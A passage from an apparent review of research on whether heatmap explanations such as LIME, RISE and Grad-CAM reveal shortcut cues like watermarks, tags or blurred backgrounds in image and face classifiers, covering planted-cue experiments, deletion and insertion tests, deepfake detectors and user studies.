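In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the subject again, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-ray task, the network had to sort images into five age groups, and the altered class was "pre-puberty".

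They confirmed reliance with the test described earlier, adding the cue to pictures without it and measuring the share whose prediction switched to the cue's class. They call this share the spurious score. A reliant network had to score above 0.85, and a normal one had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

The researchers tested four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They did not test LIME or RISE, and they used no human faces. The table gives the range of average SSIM over the four methods. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is strong.

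| Cue and comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant network's map against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag: reliant against normal network, pictures without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Tag: reliant against normal network, pictures with the tag | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Tag: normal network's map against an ideal map of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
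| Blur: reliant network's map against an ideal map of the blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Blur: reliant against normal network, pictures without the blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| Blur: reliant against normal network, pictures with the blur | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |

The heatmaps generally marked the tag when the researchers knew about it and used pictures that contained it. Results for stripes were similar. To confirm a suspected shortcut, they advise using a picture that contains the cue and making the heatmap for the class associated with that cue. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark to predict "smiling" should therefore explain the "smiling" score of a watermarked face.

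Blurred backgrounds were much harder to detect, with a weak resemblance at best. Another table in the same paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hands, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the failure is uncertain. Blur is a realistic worry for faces because portrait photographers often blur the background. LIME may do no better than the gradient methods here, because its default fill barely changes a background that is already smooth.

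#### When nobody knows about the tag

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably warns an auditor who sees only untagged pictures. Their results support this less clearly than their wording suggests. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two kinds of network differed on untagged pictures, with an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42, a weak resemblance by the paper's own rule.

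The tables don't show how much the maps differ between two normal networks trained from different random weights. If that figure is also about 0.4, the difference can't be attributed to the tag. Even if it is higher, an auditor usually has only one network, so they would have to recognise an abnormal map without a normal one to compare it with.

Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the known tag and on the resemblance between the two networks. This fits the 2018 finding that its maps mostly trace edges, and a tag has edges whether or not the network uses it.

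#### Tags that the network ignores

The false alarms are the most troubling result. For dogs, the plain gradient maps of normal networks had an SSIM of 0.76 with the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. Someone who took this resemblance as evidence of reliance would have suspected the normal networks slightly more. On the X-rays, the reliant networks' maps were usually closer to the ideal, but the normal networks' maps still scored above 0.4 in every case.

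LIME and RISE have an advantage here in principle, because hiding a tag that the classifier ignores leaves the score unchanged, so the tag gets no credit. In practice, the fill used to hide the tag may itself change the score, and a LIME display that always highlights five superpixels may include the tag by chance. These experiments don't measure how often either happens.

One smaller result bears more directly on LIME. While testing another explanation method, Adebayo and colleagues ran segmentation algorithms on the altered pictures to see whether the planted cue came out as its own segment. This worked for the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. They weren't testing LIME here, and its quickshift segmentation algorithm may do better or worse at separating a tag from its surroundings.

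#### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed networks. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, others saw results from either TCAV or influence functions, and a control group saw only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, where 5 means "definitely".

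| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not reject the reliant network with any explanation, and informed participants rejected it only with TCAV. Heatmaps had some effect, since uninformed participants rated the reliant network 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, where an unsure participant would end up, and a hint about shortcuts did not lower that rating.

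These medians are coarse, and informed participants who saw no explanation gave the normal network a 3 and the reliant one a 4, the reverse of the correct order. The study is good evidence that SmoothGrad heatmaps don't make a shortcut obvious to most people. It is weaker evidence about LIME, whose few solid patches are easier to read than scattered bright pixels.

### Heatmaps that a program can tell apart

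Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people can't see it. They trained a second classifier to tell whether a heatmap came from a clean network or one with a shortcut, instead of measuring how similar the heatmaps were. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

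The idea comes from information theory. For a classifier that sorts equal numbers of heatmaps from the two kinds of network, the average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D + e

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of heatmaps, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, and e is the extra loss from the classifier's own imperfections. With e near zero, the loss would reveal D directly. In practice e was usually too large, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. A low score can therefore mean either that the heatmaps contain little information or that the second classifier failed to find it.

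The first test of the scoring used two sets of artificial heatmaps: an ideal set that marked the shortcut when it should, and a useless set of pure noise. The new score separated them clearly, giving 0.82 for the ideal set and 0.51 for the noise. The SSIM measure for known shortcuts gave 1.000 and 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found SSIM values close to zero for pairs of random images, so the measure evidently depends heavily on how researchers prepare the maps. This is another reason not to rely on the exact numbers in the X-ray study.

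The main experiment used pictures of simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut. For each shortcut, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and 100 reliant ones, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The only real heatmap method they tried was integrated gradients, so this experiment didn't test LIME or RISE either. The second classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the heatmaps on flat white shapes and 99% to 100% on simple three-dimensional scenes.

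It did better than guessing even on pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class that never had it in training, with an accuracy of 59% to 69% on the flat shapes and at least 98% on the scenes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person, but they did not run an experiment with people.

This result shows that the heatmaps of the two kinds of network differ, but it gives an auditor no way to recognise a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Although nobody described the shortcut in words or pointed to it in the picture, the second classifier had learned from heatmaps of 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it later had to detect. An auditor who could train 70 face classifiers with a suspected watermark would already know what to look for, and could test for it by adding the watermark to some faces and checking whether the score changes.

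### A marked corner with no marker in it

Birchfield (2026) reports an experiment in which one kind of heatmap revealed a missing cue. It appears in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written with AI assistance that includes code readers can run. Birchfield trains a small network to tell cats from cars on 300 photographs of each, with a white five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner of every car photograph. A second network is trained on the same photographs without the square.

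The normal network was right on 86.5% of unmarked test pictures and 83.5% of marked ones. The other network scored 63.0% and 98.0%, which confirms its reliance on the square. Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the square's 25 pixels, about 2.4% of the picture.

| Network | Test pictures | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Marked | 0% | 0% |
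| Relies on the square | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Relies on the square | Unmarked | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM found the square in every marked picture and raised no false alarms with the normal network, and its maps still peaked in the corner for 92% of the unmarked pictures. An auditor who did not know about the square would probably ask why so many maps had a hot spot on an empty corner.

This result seems to contradict the X-ray study, possibly because the two studies differ in several ways. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM in 2022. With plain gradients, which both studies used, the corner stood out in only 56% of unmarked pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also compared whole heatmaps, while Birchfield checked one spot whose position was known. A small hot spot that always appears in the same place can be striking to a person but barely change the overall similarity between two maps.

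The shortcut was also unusually strong. It appeared in every picture of one of only two classes, always in the same place, and the network had few photographs to learn anything else from. In such a task, an unmarked corner is evidence of a cat, so Grad-CAM may have been right to highlight it. A cue that varies in position or appears in only some pictures might produce no such hot spot. The experiment compares just one network of each kind, and another pair could behave differently.

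LIME and RISE would probably not reproduce the result on unmarked pictures, because the corner has no white square to hide and most fills don't add one. A white fill, however, may have the same effect on the network as the missing marker. An auditor who uses LIME could therefore repeat the run with several fill colours and look for a region that matters with only one of them, though a reaction to the fill itself could produce the same pattern.

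Even with Grad-CAM, a hot spot on bare lips would be far less surprising than one in an empty corner of the image, because people expect a smile classifier to use the mouth.

### Hair colour and other labels on CelebA

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) measured where Grad-CAM heatmaps fall on real faces. Their network detects blond hair in CelebA, where blond people are more often women than men, so a network can use signs of gender in the face as a shortcut. With standard training, the network was only 47% accurate on its worst combination of gender and hair colour.

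The researchers used other software to outline the hair and the face in each photograph. They kept the parts of each heatmap with a value of at least 0.7 out of 1, a cut-off they chose by eye. To measure overlap, they divided the area these parts shared with each outline by the total area covered. In the photographs affected by the shortcut, the heatmaps overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair. They take this to confirm that heatmaps of biased networks tend to mark the spurious feature.

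The finding fits a gender shortcut, but a control map that ignores the classifier, such as a round blob in the middle of the picture, could produce it too. CelebA faces sit near the centre of the picture, with the hair around them. If the face fills 20% of a photograph and the blob fills 15%, all of it within the face, their overlap is 0.75 and the blob's overlap with the hair is zero. The same blob would suggest a gender shortcut in every hair-colour classifier, whether or not it had one. Comparing the heatmaps with those of a network trained on equal numbers of blond men and women would help to rule this out.

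An explanation that marks the face also does not prove that the network uses gender, because eyebrow colour is reasonable evidence of hair colour. Marani and colleagues did not plant the shortcut or edit the faces to confirm it, so it is unclear which cue the network uses, even though the correlation in the data is known.

Marani and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps were useful by blanking out the parts of each photograph that Grad-CAM had not marked, then running several existing programs that search for groups of photographs on which a classifier fails. On CelebA, the share of correct photographs among the top ten rose from 87% to 90% with one program and from 64% to 70% with another. A third was already at 100%. These small gains suggest that the heatmaps carry some information about the shortcut. They warn that their approach will miss shortcuts with no specific location in the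 image, such as noise from a particular camera.

They also tried Score-CAM, which replaces the gradients with the network's scores on masked copies of the picture and so is closer to RISE. In their examples, it marked the face more clearly than the other methods did. But there are only a handful of examples, and Score-CAM, unlike RISE, takes its masks from inside the network.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, come closer to LIME, although their method produces scores for named features instead of heatmaps. To measure how much a classifier relies on "smiling", the method goes through these steps:

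1. A model that matches pictures with text finds the 50 photographs that best fit the description.
2. The same model picks out the patches of each photograph that fit it best, usually about 7% of the picture.
3. The software hides those patches, choosing from seven fills the one that best removes the feature according to the model.
4. It records how far the classifier's score falls, and averages over the photographs.

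Like LIME, this method needs only the classifier's scores, but it hides one meaningful region at a time and leaves the rest of the face visible. As a result, it avoids copies with half the face missing, but it can miss a cue when another cue is enough to produce the same answer.

Tokas and colleagues tested the method on three networks that predict the CelebA labels "male" and "attractive". To get a reference ranking, they used existing outlines to black out each of 26 facial features in 100 photographs, then ranked the features by the average fall in the network's score. The method's ranking correlated with this reference at 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 means the same order. TCAV's ranking correlated at 0.19 to 0.32 on the same networks. They did not include LIME, RISE or any other heatmap method in the comparison.

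The reference ranking is also produced by hiding regions, so the two rankings may agree partly because they share the same errors. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity might inflate their result and ran a further experiment to address it. The comparison also can't show whether the method distinguishes between cues in the same place, such as the lip corners, teeth and lipstick.

Delzer and Bender planted a watermark on CelebA faces, but they used neither LIME nor RISE to make their heatmaps. Developers can test both methods for their own classifier. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a network that must use a known cue and checking that the chosen method finds it. For a smile classifier, developers could randomise the labels, add lipstick by software to the photographs labelled "smiling", and run LIME and RISE with the settings they plan to use. If the heatmaps don't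 highlight the lips, developers should not treat a similar result on the real classifier as a sign that it ignores lipstick. If the heatmaps do highlight the lips, developers still need the same maps from a normal smile classifier, because those may highlight the lips too.

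## Tests that remove or replace the highlighted part of a face

If a heatmap marks the mouth as important to a smile classifier, covering the mouth should lower the smile score. Anyone who can query the classifier can test this. The test doesn't require a deliberately planted spurious feature, so researchers can run it on ordinary classifiers, including those that match faces or detect fake faces.

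### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests of this kind along with RISE. They objected to judging heatmaps by how well they match boxes people draw around objects. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful heatmap marks the road and therefore scores worse against a box around the car.

The deletion test removes pixels in order of their heatmap value, highest first, and records the classifier's score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. For n equal steps it is

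(1 / n) Σₖ (yₖ₋₁ + yₖ) / 2

where yₖ is the classifier's score after step k, and k runs from 1 to n. A low value is good because it means that the score collapsed early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high value is good.

The toy face from earlier has four regions and a smile score of 0.1 + 0.7 × mouth + 0.1 × eyes. Suppose each region fills a quarter of the picture, and a hidden region contributes nothing in either test.

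| Order in the heatmap | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth, eyes, hair, background | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Eyes, mouth, hair, background | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Background, hair, eyes, mouth | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.225 |

Heatmaps that rank the regions at random average 0.5 on both tests. The scores depend only on the ranking, so a heatmap in which the mouth is barely redder than the wall behind it scores the same as one in which the mouth stands out clearly.

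On ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The order was the same on VGG16. RISE had some advantages in this comparison. It used eight times as many masked copies per picture as LIME, and the deletion test sets pixels to zero, as RISE's own masks do. Petsiuk and colleagues give no score for a random heatmap, so it is hard to say whether the 0.014 gap between RISE and LIME in deletion score is large.

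### How the fill can decide the ranking

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each test. For insertion, they restored pixels to a blurred canvas. On a plain canvas, a restored oval patch would have sharp edges that could lead the classifier to label it a balloon. Blurring avoids these edges, and it gave every method a higher score. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Using a constant value risks the missingness bias described earlier.

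On the toy face, changing only the fill can reverse the ranking of the two heatmaps. Suppose a skin-coloured patch removes the mouth's contribution, but a black patch looks like an open mouth and leaves the score unchanged. With the skin-coloured fill, the mouth-first heatmap gets 0.225 and the eyes-first heatmap 0.375, as in the table, so the mouth-first heatmap ranks higher because lower is better. With the black fill, they get 0.838 and 0.813, so the eyes-first heatmap ranks higher, although the classifier still depends mainly on the mouth.

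*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured the effect of the fill on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. It compared six gradient and attention methods, not LIME or RISE. With black squares as the fill, a random heatmap had a deletion score of 0.355 and the six methods' heatmaps scored 0.346 to 0.358, so the test barely separated them from random. When the transformer skipped the removed squares instead, the random heatmap scored 0.512 and the best two scored 0.336. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think this unnatural input probably explains the poor separation.

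### The inpainting game

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Williford, May and Byrne (2020) test this software in *Explainable Face Recognition* by replacing part of a face with a different, realistic part. They call their test the inpainting game, after the software that paints in the new features.

The test starts with two photographs of one person. Software repaints one region of the second, such as the nose, the mouth or one eye, to create a lookalike. The heatmap method must then mark the parts of the first photograph that match the real person better than the lookalike. Those parts must lie inside the repainted region, because the second photograph is otherwise unchanged.

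To score the heatmap, the researchers repaint the same region of the first photograph, but don't give this version to the heatmap method. They copy pixels from it into the original, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and check when the network's prediction switches from the real person to the lookalike. A good heatmap causes the switch while marking few pixels outside the repainted region. Because the copied pixels come from a complete face, the test never gives the network a face with a blacked-out region.

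The dataset has 561 photographs of 95 people, eight kinds of repainted region and 3,648 combinations of images. A combination counts only if the network under test treats the lookalike as a different person. Only 543 combinations passed for ResNet-101, one of the networks tested. The test therefore leaves out subtler changes that don't alter the network's decision.

Williford and colleagues tested DISE, an extension of RISE that hides only two small patches at a time and concentrates on places that a gradient-like method has already marked. They did not test LIME or plain RISE. At a threshold that wrongly marked 5% of the unaltered pixels, DISE's heatmaps switched the identity in 82% of the combinations on ResNet-101. The rate was higher for noses (93%), eyes (93%) and eyebrows (98%). When only 1% of the unaltered pixels were wrongly marked, the overall rate fell to 44%. The best rival method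 reached 79% at the 5% threshold and 27% at the 1% threshold, and it did better than DISE on a shallower network.

The eyebrow result is encouraging for masking methods. At the 1% threshold, DISE succeeded on 72% of eyebrows and the best rival on 7%. Williford and colleagues explain that the rival can separate eyebrows from eyes only if the network represents them separately, whereas a mask can cover one without the other. But DISE's small patches suit this task much better than RISE's usual masks, and DISE also needs access to the network's internals. By design, it hardly ever masks the background, so it would be poor at finding a watermark in the corner of a picture.

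DISE also receives the lookalike as part of its input, which gives it information an auditor lacks. An equivalent for smile detection would be to give the heatmap method the same face with and without lipstick and use it to locate the difference. Anyone who had both images could compare their smile scores without using a heatmap.

### LIME and RISE in face verification

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, tested LIME and RISE on face recognition. They adapted the deletion and insertion tests to a network that decides whether two photographs match. They removed the top-ranked pixels from a whole dataset, measured the network's accuracy, and repeated this with more pixels removed, rather than following the score for one picture. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage,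 for heatmaps of what makes two photographs of one person look alike. LFW is a standard set of face pairs, CPLFW has larger differences in pose, and CALFW has larger differences in age.

| Method | LFW deletion | LFW insertion | CPLFW deletion | CPLFW insertion | CALFW deletion | CALFW insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 35.7 | 80.8 | 26.6 | 72.7 | 34.0 | 78.6 |
| RISE | 34.5 | 82.8 | 31.3 | 68.2 | 32.4 | 80.4 |
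| Grad-CAM | 50.0 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 | 69.3 |
| CorrRISE | 23.4 | 87.2 | 18.0 | 78.5 | 22.6 | 83.8 |

RISE did slightly better than LIME on two of the datasets, and LIME did clearly better on the one with varied poses. Five methods designed for face recognition, including CorrRISE, beat both on every deletion test and on most insertion tests. CorrRISE, Lu and colleagues' own method, is closely related to RISE. It hides ten square patches at a time and calculates the correlation between each pixel's visibility and the match score. Random masking can evidently work better on faces than it does in standard RISE. However, Lu and colleagues ran RISE and LIME with code that other researchers had adapted for face matching, and a better adaptation might narrow the gap.

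The comparison has no control map, such as a round blob at the centre of each image. Because the photographs are tight crops with the face in the middle, removing that blob would take out the nose and much of the eyes and mouth, and accuracy would surely fall quickly. Without a score for the blob, the comparison can't show how much of LIME's or RISE's result comes from information about the network.

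Lu and colleagues also mention that a network can mistakenly match two different people when both faces are masked, so they mask only one photograph at a time when they make heatmaps. Such a false match is an example of a face network using a mask as a feature.

### Deepfake detectors

Blanking out parts of a face is especially risky with a deepfake detector, which looks for signs of tampering. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, cite earlier experiments in which blanking or blurring regions could even raise a detector's accuracy on fakes. Their own test leaves the face looking almost the same:

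1. Divide a fake face into about 50 segments of similar pixels.
2. Average the heatmap over each segment and pick the top one, two or three.
3. Add faint noise to those segments only, adjusting it up to 50 times to push the detector towards "real".
4. Measure how many fakes the detector still recognises.

The test used 1,270 frames for each of the four kinds of fake in FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. DeepFakes uses a neural network to replace one person's face with another's, and FaceSwap does the same with computer graphics. Face2Face transfers an expression, and NeuralTextures alters the area around the mouth. The table gives the detector's accuracy after changes to the top three segments. Lower accuracy means a better heatmap.

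| Heatmap | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the picture | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| SOBOL | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.313 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.432 |
| RISE | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |

SOBOL is another masking method, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. LIME did best on three kinds of fake and was a close second to SHAP on FaceSwap, while RISE did worst on three kinds. LIME's fall from 0.978 to 0.245 on DeepFakes is striking because three segments cover only about 6% of the picture.

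Some of LIME's lead may come from the scoring. Tsigos and colleagues ran LIME on the same segments that the test later altered, so its heatmap already had one score per segment. The other methods did not use these segments, so their heatmaps had to be averaged over them. A smooth RISE region that straddles a boundary, for example, gives similar averages to the segments on both sides, and the wrong one can easily rank higher. SHAP and SOBOL had a similar disadvantage but still beat RISE in most cases, so the segments can't explain the whole gap. Repeating the test with square tiles would show how much the choice of segments matters.

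Another test, run on a subset of 150 images per type, ranked the methods differently. It makes the heatmap from the real version of each face and then alters the marked regions in the fake. SOBOL did best on three types of fake, and RISE beat LIME on three. Tsigos and colleagues reasonably prefer their own test because users want to know why a picture looks fake. But LIME's first place depends on which version of the face is used to make the heatmap, and other researchers used the real one.

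The test also finds only segments where carefully chosen noise can fool the detector, and the detector may normally rely on other segments. The comparison has no control with randomly chosen segments, so the fall to 0.686 for RISE might be no larger than random segments would produce.

#### Fills that look like the original face

Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, use the same kind of noise to make the heatmaps themselves. They first search for a copy of the whole fake that looks unchanged to a person but that the detector classifies as real. LIME and RISE then fill the hidden regions with pixels from this copy, so every masked picture still looks like an intact face. The table again shows accuracy after changes to the top three segments.

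| Heatmap and fill | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colour | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
| LIME, altered copy | 0.205 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.056 |
| RISE, blanked regions | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |
| RISE, altered copy | 0.618 | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.322 |

The new, realistic fill helped LIME on all four kinds of fake. It helped RISE on two but made RISE worse on the other two, Face2Face and FaceSwap. The new fill is also slower, and LIME takes about 21 seconds per picture with it instead of 4.

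LIME's gain is partly expected, because its heatmap now marks the places where noise changes the detector's answer, and the test adds the same kind of noise. Tsigos and colleagues argue that making the heatmap and testing it don't overlap, since the first step alters the whole picture and the second alters only the chosen segments. That rules out using the same altered picture twice, but both steps still reward sensitivity to the same kind of change.

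This fill is also less useful for finding facial shortcuts because it leaves the teeth and lipstick visible in the altered copy. A smile classifier's heatmap made this way would show where faint noise can change the classifier's output, but not what happens when the teeth are removed.

### Heatmaps of detectors that perform badly

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that Grad-CAM heatmaps were more faithful when the detector was better at telling fakes from real pictures. Biswas tested the detector on fakes from 20 image generators. For each generator, Biswas measured the detector's skill as the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real picture, which is 0.5 for guessing. To measure faithfulness, Biswas divided each picture into 64 squares, removed them one at a time, and compared the squares' ranking by score change with their ranking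 in the heatmap. Skill and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.94 across the generators.

An ordinary deletion curve had suggested the opposite. A good detector often gives a fake a probability very close to 1, so removing important evidence may barely change it. Biswas therefore compared rankings, which don't depend on the size of the changes.

The finding may not carry over to LIME or RISE, which Biswas did not test. If it did, heatmaps would be least reliable for the faces that a classifier handles worst. VGG19's heatmaps for people with intellectual disabilities would then call for caution, because it recognised only 19% of their expressions. Part of the correlation has a less worrying explanation. When a detector is very uncertain whether a picture is fake, removing a square may change the score mostly at random, and no heatmap could predict those changes.

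High skill doesn't rule out a shortcut either, and a skilled classifier that relies on watermarks might have perfectly faithful heatmaps.

### Control maps and a shortcut with no location

Kuturin and colleagues tried to repair their detector of AI-generated product photographs, which had learned to tell WebP files from JPEGs. They had excluded images with faces, so the results apply to faces only by analogy, but the attempts show how persistent such a shortcut can be. The researchers first converted the generated pictures to WebP and retrained the detector. It then scored 0.9976 out of 1 on converted files but caught only 24.7% of generated pictures in their original format, because it had learned to recognise the conversion step, which only the generated training pictures had gone through.

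The second repair passed both classes through the same final conversion. In a separate check, the researchers saved each of 3,000 pictures with eight different compression histories and counted how many changed label under at least one. With the first repair, 59% of the pictures changed label, compared with 33% for the detector they finally chose. This check reveals the shortcut because it changes the whole picture at once, and it uses no heatmaps.

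A test that removes one region at a time is badly suited to a cue spread across the whole image, such as traces of compression. If the traces are spread evenly over 64 squares, removing any square takes away 1/64 of the evidence, so every order of removal gives the same curve and no heatmap can beat a random one. If the traces are stronger around sharp edges, a heatmap that marks the eyes and lips can pass the test even though the detector responds only to compression.

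Kuturin and colleagues tested which of 17 heatmaps contained real information by comparing each with a control map of random noise. They replaced the highlighted regions with blur, in order, and measured the average fall in the detector's raw score. A heatmap passed if its advantage over the random map was clearly above zero. Twelve passed on 200 real photographs locally edited with AI, and eight passed on 60 fully generated images. The 17 included two other control maps, a blob at the centre and a map of the picture's edges, and neither passed on either set.

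RISE passed the test on both sets and had the largest advantage on the edited photographs. LIME was not among the 17 methods, but a simpler method that blurs one superpixel at a time passed only on the edited photographs. None of the Grad-CAM variants passed on either set.

RISE's heatmaps had positive values for only five of the 200 edited photographs, because RISE averages the detector's raw score, which is negative when the detector leans towards "real". The ranking of the regions was still informative, but an auditor using a display that coloured only positive values would have seen blank heatmaps for the other 195. Debiased RISE should avoid this problem.

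These passes come from the repaired detector. On the detector from the first repair, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, the researchers found that no heatmap did better than random noise, which they attribute to the detector's score hardly changing with the picture. Changing the fill from blur to an average colour on that detector also reversed the sign of the result for their superpixel methods. They did not repeat this comparison on the repaired detector, so its 12 and eight passes have been shown for only one fill.

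The control maps did much better when heatmaps were judged by whether they pointed to the edited area. The highest point of the edge map fell inside that area in 65% of the 200 photographs, more often than for any real method that gave a usable heatmap for all of them. The figure for the centre blob was 56%. Judging heatmaps this way would therefore favour an edge detector that does not use the classifier over those methods.

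### Good deletion scores for shortcuts that nobody would notice

A heatmap can do well on a deletion test without showing the viewer that the classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose a smile classifier depends entirely on a watermark that covers 1% of the picture, and outputs 0.9 when the watermark is present and 0.1 when it is not. A perfect heatmap ranks the watermark first and gets a deletion score of about 0.10. A heatmap that ranks a tenth of the picture, all of it around the mouth, above the watermark gets about 0.18. That is much closer to the perfect score than to 0.5, the average score if the watermark were ranked at random. If the display colours only the top tenth of the pixels, the viewer sees the area around the mouth highlighted but not the watermark.

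Even a perfect deletion score can't show which cue inside a region matters. Covering the mouth would remove the evidence used by both a classifier that relies on lip corners and one that relies on teeth, so the same heatmap would get the same score for both.

If the test uses only photographs without a watermark, it can confirm that the heatmap is faithful for those photographs, but it can't show what happens when a watermark appears.

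Kuturin and colleagues describe the heatmap of a classifier with a shortcut as "a faithful map of the wrong cause", and argue that developers should deal with shortcuts before evaluating heatmaps. Poolpol and colleagues make a similar point about medical scans, where a heatmap can be faithful but useless to a doctor because the classifier relies on something unrelated to the disease. In a deletion test, nobody judges whether the highlighted region makes sense. Kuturin and colleagues did not study their detector's heatmaps with the moderators who would use it, so they could not say whether the heatmaps would help anyone make better decisions.

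## Whether people spot the shortcut from a heatmap

Even a faithful heatmap exposes a shortcut only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people do so when they introduced LIME, using a deliberately bad classifier.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a wolf-or-husky classifier trained on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

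The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

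| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named snow only when they were asked again with LIME's explanations. Some of them might have named it without LIME, since 12 others had already thought of snow, among other patterns, from the photographs alone, and being asked the same question twice suggests that the first answer missed something. The study can't rule this out because no students looked at the photographs again without explanations.

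The students never saw a normal classifier, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. They might also have distrusted a sound wolf classifier if LIME had marked a patch of snow for it.

Snow is also an easy cue to recognise because it lies outside the animal, covers much of the picture and looks nothing like grass. In a smile classifier, a similar cue would be a watermark in the corner of the photograph rather than visible teeth.

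### The same animals with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky and wolf task with 242 people and added the missing control groups. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers, then had to predict its answers to new photographs, shown without heatmaps, rather than say whether they trusted it. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so anyone who just recognised the animals would do badly.

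In the last of three rounds, people who had studied the photographs without heatmaps correctly predicted 63% of the classifier's answers. Those who had seen a control map of each photograph's most eye-catching parts predicted 61%. People scored 84% with Grad-CAM and 78% with either SmoothGrad or occlusion, which covers one patch at a time. Over the whole experiment, these three methods did significantly better than no heatmap, but three other gradient methods did not. Heatmaps can therefore help people see that a classifier uses the background, and a second look or extra attention doesn't explain the gain. But Colin and colleagues did not test LIME or RISE.

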